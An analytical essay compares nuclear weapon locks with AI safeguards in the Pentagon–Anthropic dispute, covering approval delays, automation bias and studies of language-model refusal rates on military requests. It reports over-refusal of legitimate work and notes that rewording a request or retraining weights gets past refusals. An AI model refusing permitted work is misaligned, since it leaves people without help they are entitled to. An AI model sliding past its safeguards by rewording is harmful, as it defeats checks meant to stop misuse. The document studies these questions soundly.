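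OpenAI's denial confirms that the department asked for the clause. The released text sets no figure for "minimal" and lists no types of request, so it does not show what the department wanted the models to stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer refusals of legitimate requests, which Anthropic would presumably have wanted too when it dealt with the health agency's complaints. A useful clause would count refusals of legitimate and illegitimate requests separately, because a supplier can reach a low overall rate by training the model to agree to everything.

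### The two sets of objections side by side

| Objection | Nuclear locks | AI safeguards | Same cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device failure | The lock or its battery breaks | A model refuses a legitimate request | No |
| Delay | The crew waits for a code | The system waits for a person's consent | Yes, for approval steps |
| Loss of the authoriser | An attack destroys the headquarters that holds the codes | Jamming cuts off the operator, or the supplier withdraws | Yes for jamming, no for withdrawal |
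| Distrust of commanders | Civilians fear that officers will fire without orders | A supplier limits what the government may do | Partly |
| Falling behind a rival | Minor in the dispute over locks | Central | No |

A broken lock on a nuclear weapon is a physical fault, like the corrosion in the W47 warhead, and inspectors can estimate from a sample how common it is. A model that wrongly refuses a request has misjudged it rather than broken down. Government lawyers argued in July that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An appeals judge similarly called Anthropic's model "unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

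If a model might unexpectedly refuse, it might also unexpectedly target an ambulance, which is a reason to test it more. On testing, Hegseth's position is close to the opposite of General Lemnitzer's. Hegseth wants the forces to depend on new devices sooner, whereas Lemnitzer and the congressional committee that questioned him wanted more proof first. Lemnitzer complained that engineers were hurrying the lock. The transcript from the National Security Archive shows that the committee did not want locks on every weapon before the forces had operational experience with them.

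Holifield, the committee's chairman, worried about "operational obstruction or delay". An approval step for military AI raises the same worry, because in both cases someone has to receive a message and act on it while time runs out. The nuclear remedy was to unlock weapons early. Anthropic's missile-defence exception would work similarly, by giving permission before the attack.

One difference, however, favours Michael. A PAL code unlocks a warhead for any valid order, whatever the target, so nobody has to foresee the occasion. An exception to a usage policy has to describe the use in advance, so an officer who put Claude to a lawful but unforeseen use could be in breach of contract.

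Jamming that cuts a drone off from its operator recreates the problem Lemnitzer imagined, in which a headquarters wants to give authorisation but cannot get through. Michael said on the podcast that Ukrainian and Russian forces send drones that have lost their links into a "kill box", an area where they hunt by themselves, and have begun to use AI for this. His fear about Anthropic is different, because he imagines reaching the company by phone and being refused, which better radios and spare copies of a code would not prevent.

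Both disputes involve distrust of commanders. State Department officials distrusted their own government's officers, and once complained that a Joint Chiefs paper read as if units would use nuclear weapons "when and how they see fit", according to the website President and the Bomb. Michael's answer to Anthropic, "We're not knuckle draggers here," has some of the hurt pride of the Air Force officers who said they had no "goof off" personnel. He also thinks that rules of engagement in Afghanistan tied soldiers' hands, and that commanders should have clear limits and otherwise use their judgement.

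Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits, and only the one about surveillance involves distrust of what a government might do. Amodei argued that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible and that some uses could undermine democratic values. On autonomous weapons, he argued that the model was not reliable enough. He wrote to Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the department on operations. Michael more or less agrees about reliability. He said that a system posing a real risk to civilians was not ready to launch, and that the department was "not even close" to full autonomy of that kind. The two men differ mainly on who should decide when an autonomous weapon is ready.

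Michael argues that AI safeguards could leave American forces behind a rival, a claim Lemnitzer did not make about locks on nuclear weapons at the 1962 hearing. Lemnitzer did talk about Soviet strength, but to argue for stronger forces in Europe. Michael told AI companies that China was stealing their models and would strip out the guardrails, leaving American forces with a less capable version of the same software. His argument is sound but incomplete, because the size of the handicap depends on how often the guarded model refuses legitimate military requests, and he gave no figure for that.

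### Delay in adopting a system

Hegseth worries more about months lost before a system reaches the troops than about minutes lost in firing, which worried the officers of 1962. Michael was talking about the speed of adoption when he said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

This objection mattered little in the nuclear dispute because many of the weapons were already in the field when engineers fitted the locks. If a lock came late, the weapon was unprotected but still available. An AI system is tested and certified before it enters service, so the troops go without it if certification is late.

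Hegseth argues that armies learn by using things. He wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. The war in Ukraine makes this plausible. Michael attributes 70 per cent of casualties there to drones, and each side has to keep responding to the other's changes. The war shows that fast adaptation is valuable, but not how much of the delay in American programmes comes from safeguards. In the same memo, Hegseth blames contracting, hiring and data sharing, and officials could speed those up without dropping any tests.

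A hypothetical example shows when Hegseth's ranking would be right. An existing defence stops 60 of every 100 attacking drones. A new AI system would stop 80, but it may have a fault that cuts the figure to 40. Testing would find and fix the fault, but it takes three months. If 100 drones attack each month, waiting lets through 60 drones that a fault-free new system would have stopped. If commanders field the system immediately and it has the fault, 40 more drones get through each month than with a fault-free system, until someone fixes it.

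| Time to find and fix the fault in the field | Extra drones let through if the fault exists | Chance of a fault above which testing first is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 120 | 50 per cent |
| 6 months | 240 | 25 per cent |

So an army under daily attack, with engineers close to the front, may be better off skipping the test. In peacetime, three months of testing lets no drones through, and the only drawbacks are lost practice and the risk that war begins during those months. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" removes this distinction between war and peace. The example also covers only missed drones. A fault that made the system fire on friendly aircraft or on a crowd would justify testing even if it were much less likely.

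Fast adoption can also reduce readiness. The Pentagon integrated Claude deeply into its classified work before its leaders had settled the terms of use or arranged a replacement, and Michael was alarmed in January partly because of that dependence. Adopting Claude more slowly and securing a second supplier first would have left him less exposed to a refusal or a cut-off.

### Policy since September 2026

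Recent policy has mostly favoured speed even more. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to drive the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders want new powers from Congress but note that the secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress does not legislate. Hegseth also issued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Those approvals are for acquiring a weapon, not for firing it, so the guidance addresses the newer kind of delay.

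The Pentagon's October guidance on AI procurement supports Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It follows up on the January memo's ban on models with ideological "tuning".

Outsiders now have a harder time seeing who is responsible for the Pentagon's main AI programmes. The office that runs them was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order in September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. Its programmes continue, but its website now names only two officials, and spokesmen would not confirm who directs Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

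A congressional watchdog found that some Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Air Force similarly bypassed a safety feature on nuclear bombs kept on alert. In practice, then, the AI safeguards impose less restraint than the written rules require, and perhaps cause less delay.

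## How much delay do human approval steps add, and when does it matter?

An approval step delays an attack only if the approving officer takes longer to decide than the operation can spare. A one-minute check can make a missile interception fail but make no difference to an air strike planned the day before. The delay grows when many decisions reach the same officer at once, a problem that locks on nuclear weapons did not have.

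### A time budget for one decision

Before a weapon can hit a target, a person or machine has to detect the target, identify it and approve the attack, and the weapon then has to reach it. All of this must happen before the target escapes, does its damage or becomes too hard to find. The time available for approval is whatever remains after the other steps.

The table works through two cases. The 90-second figure comes from Emil Michael's example of a hypersonic missile about to release decoys. All the other figures are invented.

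| | Missile interception | Planned air strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window | 90 seconds | 8 hours |
| Detection | 20 seconds | 1 hour |
| Assessment | 15 seconds | 2 hours |
| Weapon preparation and flight | 40 seconds | 3 hours |
| Time left for approval | 15 seconds | 2 hours |

If the officer takes one minute in each case, the interceptor arrives 45 seconds too late, while the air strike is not delayed. A ten-second approval would be fast enough for the interception, but approval times vary. If they average ten seconds but one in five takes more than 15, the defence would miss its chance to intercept one missile in five.

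After US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Air Force, which controlled the crews, required its specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to work, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. Hawley is an Army psychologist who has studied the system since the late 1970s, and he is credible on this point because he is no enthusiast for automation. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

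When time is short, a military can let operators veto shots instead of requiring them to approve each one. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A veto adds no delay, but an operator who is confused or looking elsewhere in effect approves the shot. American forces have accepted this for decades in some defensive systems. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and the Phalanx gun can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

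Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. His account also gives some support to Michael's view that interception in space is a low-risk use. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once Safeguard was authorized to start, its computer mostly ran the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which works lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify.

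Some approval time is avoidable. In 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion website, published a scene in which an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. The officer first asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. That question doesn't depend on the target, so somebody could have settled it weeks earlier, much as crews unlocked nuclear weapons early.

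AI also changes the time budget by shortening the other steps. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. DefenseScoop reported that Cooper said AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force commander who credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

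If the time available stays the same, faster assessment leaves more of it for approval. It also makes approval look worse, because approval becomes a larger share of the total. If assessment takes an hour and approval takes five minutes, approval accounts for 8 per cent of the total. If assessment drops to one minute, the same five minutes account for 83 per cent. An officer trying to speed up the process will naturally look at approval because it is now the longest step, even though it takes no longer than before and faster assessment has freed almost an hour.

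### A lock opens once, but approvals queue

A PAL delays firing only until the crew has entered the code, whereas an approval step adds time to every decision. Each decision may also have to wait for the ones before it.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly the waits build up. Suppose that cases reach one reviewer at random moments, that review times also vary at random, and that the reviewer takes cases in order. The mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

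1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in an hour of steady work. At five minutes per case, capacity is 12 an hour.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Cases ahead of a new arrival, on average | Mean time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50 per cent | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75 per cent | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92 per cent | 11 | 1 hour |
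| 12 or more | 100 per cent | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The fourth column follows from the third. With 11 arrivals an hour, a new case has an average of 11 others ahead of it. At five minutes each, those 11 and the new case take an hour. The reviewer works no slower than before and is still sometimes idle, but cases arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is busy 92 per cent of the time has little spare time to clear the backlog.

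An exercise with six cases an hour would therefore give a misleading picture of a war with 11 an hour, because the delay would be six times as long with less than twice as many cases. A commander who has only seen the exercise might blame the reviewer, or the whole idea of review, for the delay.

The same arithmetic suggests two simple ways to shorten the delay without requiring anyone to review less carefully. Adding a second reviewer to share the queue of 11 cases an hour cuts the mean time from an hour to a little over six minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean time with one reviewer would fall to about 33 minutes, because one long case could no longer hold up everything behind it. Adding a reviewer isn't possible, though, if the rules reserve the decision for one particular commander.

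### A thousand targets in a day

The best-known number cited by critics of rapid targeting comes from the war in Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Pentagon's Maven system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this is ten times what was possible before Maven.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that does not mean anyone had only 86 seconds to decide. At five minutes each, a thousand reviews take about 83 hours of work. That would require between three and four people working without pause all day, or at least 11 people in eight-hour shifts. If reviewers rejected one proposal in five, they would have to review 1,250 to approve 1,000, which would require more than four people working at any moment.

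Queues grow when reviewers are fully occupied, as three or four people working without pause would be. If the cases arrived at random and four reviewers were on duty, each case would wait about seven minutes on average before anyone opened it. With five reviewers, the wait would be just over one minute.

Spending half an hour on each target would take about 21 reviewers at a time, or 63 over three shifts, which is a small number for an armed force. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a Maven-equipped cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. A force that saves staff on that scale can spare 63 reviewers. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, which these staffing figures make plausible if armed forces assign some of the people they save to checking. Trained analysts and lawyers may be harder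 to find than these numbers suggest.

Reviews also need not keep pace with the strikes, because they can be done beforehand. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning, and that the strikes had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). American forces spent about 30 days moving into position before the attack. If reviewers had spread 1,000 targets over those 30 days, they would have had about 33 a day, and five people dividing them up could have spent an hour on each without delaying the strikes.

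Early approval of a target, unlike early unlocking of a warhead, can go out of date, because a building may change hands or fill with people after the review. Defense One (2026) takes the mistaken strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. That may be right, but an unhurried reviewer could have made the same mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

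CENTCOM has since strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, and engineers have changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Automatic flags could also help with the queue. If they marked 100 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful, reviewers could spend half an hour on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 900. This would take 80 hours, slightly less than spending five minutes on every target. However, the flags may depend on the same records that could be wrong.

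Review probably became harder as the war went on, even though the pace fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. At five minutes per target, slightly more than one reviewer working around the clock could keep up. But once planners use up a prepared list, they have to find and approve new targets within hours. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start demanding more targets and asking how fast staff can generate them.

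The case for speed is good on the first day, because an attack on many sites at once can blind air defences and destroy missiles before anyone launches them. Caine credited the opening strikes with winning local control of the air. The case is weaker later on. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If a force is going to run out of fixed targets anyway, it gains little by hitting each one a few hours sooner. Speed matters more against a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in an hour.

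### What a rushed approval is worth

Feldstein also said that operators have an "exceedingly small" time to review each target, but gave no figure. The best-known figure comes from another war and is disputed. In 2024, journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers approved targets from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the outlets' figures baseless and said that its systems help human analysts rather than replace them. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 1,000 targets in less than six hours. A busy headquarters might understandably drift towards that pace, but it is hard to see what the person would contribute at that speed.

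Psychologists warned about over-reliance on automation long before the current systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms of it. People may fail to act because the machine did not alert them, or they may follow the machine when it is wrong. Their example of the second is the Patriot missile system.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, partly because Hawley and his colleagues had found that the software handled unusual situations badly. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was delighted with the results. By 2002 automatic was the default. The Army also shortened training and used less experienced crews. Hawley had written a paper on the dangers in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

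In the first of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any engagement, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. This safeguard relied on everyone remembering, under stress, which mode the system was in. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher became available, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

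Automatic mode was only part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. Training had rewarded quick reactions and trust in the system, so the approval step did not help. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

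The Navy's Aegis does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy has run it in nearly the opposite way, with several qualified sailors working to identify each aircraft even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. This approach also failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The crew would have done better to rely on Aegis, which had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Instead the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

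The comparison is useful because the technology is similar, but it rests on a few accidents, 15 years apart and in different conditions. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation, attributing the malfunction to decisions made during software development, including a gap between Patriot's users and its contractors. It argues that a better Army culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Both explanations could be true. If the software gives a tired operator a confusing picture, more training and time will help only up to a point.

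Recent experiments suggest that language models, which Maven now includes, may make over-reliance worse. Washington Technology describes two from early 2026. Researchers at Wharton found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither experiment tested officers choosing targets, who might be more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they have less time. The Pentagon could measure this, but Washington Technology found little evidence that it was.

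A reviewer's value depends mostly on whether they examine the images themselves. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven has improved a great deal since, so these figures are only illustrative. Of 100 Maven labels, 60 would be right and 40 wrong. An analyst who judged every image independently, and was right 84 per cent of the time, would reject about 34 of the wrong labels and about 10 of the right ones. An analyst who accepted nine labels in ten without looking would also count as a human in the loop, but would reject only three or four of the wrong ones.

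### Comparison with a lock whose code everyone knows

At worst, a rushed approval is an official safeguard that people perform but that stops nothing, like the code of eight zeros that every Minuteman crew reportedly knew. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, gives a medical example. A radiation-therapy machine halted so often with unexplained errors that its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes dozens of times a day. They also pressed P when the errors were real, and one patient received repeated overdoses.

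Even a hurried reviewer can catch some errors. A 20-second look may reveal a red cross on a roof, so it offers some protection, unlike a code that everyone involved already knows. If 50 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each and spotted one error in five would prevent ten wrongful attacks in less than six hours, a result few other safeguards could match for so little work.

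The calculation changes if people become less careful because they know a reviewer will check their work. Suppose the analysts who prepare the targets relax a little, and the number of errors rises from 50 to 65. The reviewer catches 13 and 52 get through, two more than with no reviewer. These figures are invented too, but they show that a weak check is worth having as long as the people whose work it covers don't rely on it as if it were a strong one.

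Approval also makes a named person responsible for each attack. This is useful because someone who may have to explain a decision has a reason to think about it, but it is also easy to abuse. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, arguing that he could still have stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation did not mention the people who had chosen the default mode and cut the training.

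Human approval also does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Crootof (2026), writing in Lawfare, describes two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. The government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". If responsibility is the reason for keeping an approval step, it should extend to whoever decides how many reviewers there are and how much time they have.

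Some checks add no delay because they happen after the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine decided. Such checks come too late for people already hit by mistake, but they can prevent later mistakes. The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence and the evidence for every AI-recommended strike, and review those records later. It also proposes a second approver for the riskiest strikes, with a fixed limit on the added delay.

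A unit can also test whether its approvals are worth the time they take. Sandia hired people to pick its locks, and a headquarters could similarly put known errors into an exercise and count how many its reviewers reject at different speeds. If they catch 40 out of 50 at five minutes each and five out of 50 at 20 seconds, the commander knows that the longer review catches 35 more errors. The errors would have to be unfamiliar to the reviewers. Hawley reports that after the Army changed its training, Patriot crews in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

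## Is a model's refusal like a locked weapon?

A locked weapon and a refusing model can both leave an officer without something they need when they need it. But a PAL checks only whether someone has entered the right code, so it opens equally for a lawful order, an unlawful one and a thief who has stolen the code. A language model instead responds to the content of the request, and it tends to refuse whatever resembles the requests its developers trained it to turn down.

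A PAL and a model therefore make different mistakes. A working PAL accepts the right code whether the use is good or bad. A model can stop some bad uses, but it can also refuse an authorised officer's legitimate question. Its reply may change with the wording, whereas a PAL rejects a wrong code however the crew enters it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a student cyber-defence contest. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused a student's request for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. When the researchers changed "competition try-out" to "challenge", and a remark about training "cyber athletes" to one about improving skills, the model answered in full.

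In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because of the same kind of sorting. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not say how many prompts Claude refused or what they were about, but it found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or disliked the remedy. The court ruled for Anthropic about a month before the D.C. Circuit decided a related case for the government.

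Whatever its technical form, that remedy resembled a code because it depended on who the customer was, and the agency's staff did not have to find acceptable wording. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train out most of its refusals, whereas engineers designed the PAL to resist the people holding the weapon.

### Three studies with very different results

The highest refusal rates come from a study by EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans for realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. The veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. They counted flat refusals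 separately from deflections, in which the model gives a vague reply or changes the subject.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent of the questions. Among the public models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest, at 1.5 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2 per cent, refused 45.1 per cent and deflected 12.8 per cent. Training on military material did not necessarily reduce refusals, since one of EdgeRunner's own models refused 96.7 per cent.

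A company that builds military models has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones refuse too much, but the scoring looks reasonably sound. Three models, used as judges, put the same reply in the same category at least 98.6 per cent of the time. They judged only replies containing a phrase such as "I can't", so a deflection in other words would have counted as an answer. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The veterans picked ones that models were likely to refuse, so the results show how models handle difficult cases, not how often they refuse in routine use. The set also contained no requests that a model ought to refuse, so it cannot show what benefits refusals might have.

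*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals. The researchers turned passages from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions, and gave them to 21 models. One question was about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. Only six models refused any questions, and the one that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused nine, or 1.7 per cent. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal. Wrong answers were a bigger problem. Qwen averaged 82.4 per cent, so it got roughly nine questions wrong for each one it refused.

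The researchers removed violent wording by hand so that refusals would not just reflect filters reacting to keywords. That makes sense in a test of whether models know the law, but it removes the most likely cause of refusals in real military work. Even in the edited questions, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger a few refusals. The breakdown by category may be unreliable, because the paper reports that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories but lists only seven refusals.

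The third study, by Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, used 2,390 prompts that students typed during a competition to defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them overall, ranging from 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to tighten a system's security settings and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to read through activity logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest.

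Models refused 21.8 per cent of students' prompts that indicated permission with a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defenders, and 11.6 per cent of prompts without such a phrase. When the researchers had the phrases removed, the first rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that people who try to trick a model often claim to have permission, so models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. A PAL, by contrast, responds only to proof of authority.

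The finding about permission is plausible, but it is based on few cases. Judging from the percentages, only about 130 prompts mentioned permission, so the rewriting removed roughly ten refusals. Models do not always give the same reply twice, and the paper reports no test that repeated the original prompts unchanged. The study's most striking figure, a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts that combined a claim of permission with attack vocabulary, seems to be based on about ten prompts. The overall refusal rate is also probably too high. In a sample of 200 replies, the software that counted refusals found them in 50 per cent, and human readers in 35 per cent.

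### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of models explains little of the gap between 98 per cent and 2 per cent, because some models appear in more than one study. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions and none of the questions on military law. DeepSeek R1 refused fewer of the veterans' questions than any other public model but had the second-highest refusal rate on military law. A refusal rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and a buyer who chose a model by its rank in one study might get one of the models that refused most in the other.

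The requests in the studies also differed. A multiple-choice question about the law already contains the right answer, and choosing it gives nobody a new ability to do harm. In many of their questions, the veterans presumably asked for information that a terrorist might also want, since FitzGerald and colleagues say soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics. The students' requests fell between these two kinds, because people who defend computers use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them.

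How often a model refuses depends partly on how a question is worded, even when the subject stays the same. FitzGerald and colleagues had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. GPT-4.1 refused 87.3 per cent of the originals but 52.3 per cent of the variations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 45.1 and 29.3 per cent. Refusals may have fallen partly because the models that wrote the variations toned them down. Refusal rates also depend on a model's settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the veterans' questions when it replied at once and 83.3 per cent when it reasoned first.

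A headquarters would send a model a mixture of easy and difficult requests. Suppose the model refuses 45 per cent of difficult requests, such as questions like the veterans', and 1 per cent of the rest. It would refuse about 3 per cent of all requests if one in 20 were difficult, and about 1.4 per cent if one in 100 were. Even with overall rates this low, an officer who works on explosives or terrorism all day would be refused nearly half the time.

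Finding the rate that matters would require drawing a random sample of real military requests, having officers and lawyers mark which were proper, and counting the refusals in each group. The Pentagon is well placed to do this because it already tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. A deployed model does not change by itself, so a good test would stay valid until the department replaced the model.

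### What newer models do

Results from 2026 models fall between the extremes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, asking each model for a plan of action. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent of requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4 per cent. Large models with downloadable weights refused between 2.9 and 5.1 per cent, and small ones that run on a laptop refused 1.5 per cent or less. These requests were openly violent, unlike the questions on military law, but the researchers had not selected them for being likely to provoke a refusal.

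| Study | Requests | Lowest and highest refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 questions chosen as likely to provoke refusal | 25.8 and 98.2 per cent (public models) |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 cyber-defence prompts from a contest | 6.6 and 19.5 per cent |
| Li and colleagues | 136 battle scenarios | 0.7 and 18.4 per cent |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice questions on law and ethics | 0 and 1.7 per cent |

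Li and colleagues also scored how often each model's plans complied with the law of war, and concluded that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. This holds among the three leading commercial models, where Claude refused least and had the best legal score, 92 per cent, but not across all nine models. The small models almost never refused, and their plans complied in only 31 to 38.5 per cent of cases; many of the violations were approvals of strikes on hospitals. Refusing more probably does not make a model more lawful, but developers who work on refusals also seem to work on legal compliance. A contract that asks only for "minimal refusal rates" could therefore be met by a model whose plans often break the law of war.

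Refusal rates can also change quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a filter that hands some biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these handovers by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension with a stricter computer security filter, it warned that the filter would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In both cases, Anthropic had to choose between more false alarms and more missed misuse. A PAL doesn't require that choice because it can reject every wrong code without ever rejecting the right one.

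### Ten improper requests in a thousand

Even an accurate model will refuse more proper requests than improper ones if improper requests are rare enough. Suppose officers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 10 are improper. The model correctly refuses nine of the improper requests (90 per cent) and wrongly refuses about 20 of the 990 proper ones (2 per cent). About 69 per cent of its refusals are therefore wrong, so an officer who is refused has probably made a proper request.

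| False refusal rate | Proper requests refused | Improper requests refused | Share of refusals that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 per cent | 2 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 20 | 9 | 69 per cent |
| 12 per cent | 119 | 9 | 93 per cent |

The last row uses roughly the rate that Campbell and colleagues found. Soldiers who meet refusals at that rate will learn to ignore them, reword the request or use something else. The example probably also overstates how well the model works, because someone with bad intentions can reword a request too. If half of the nine improper requests it refused got through on a second attempt, the model would stop four or five improper requests while refusing 20 proper ones.

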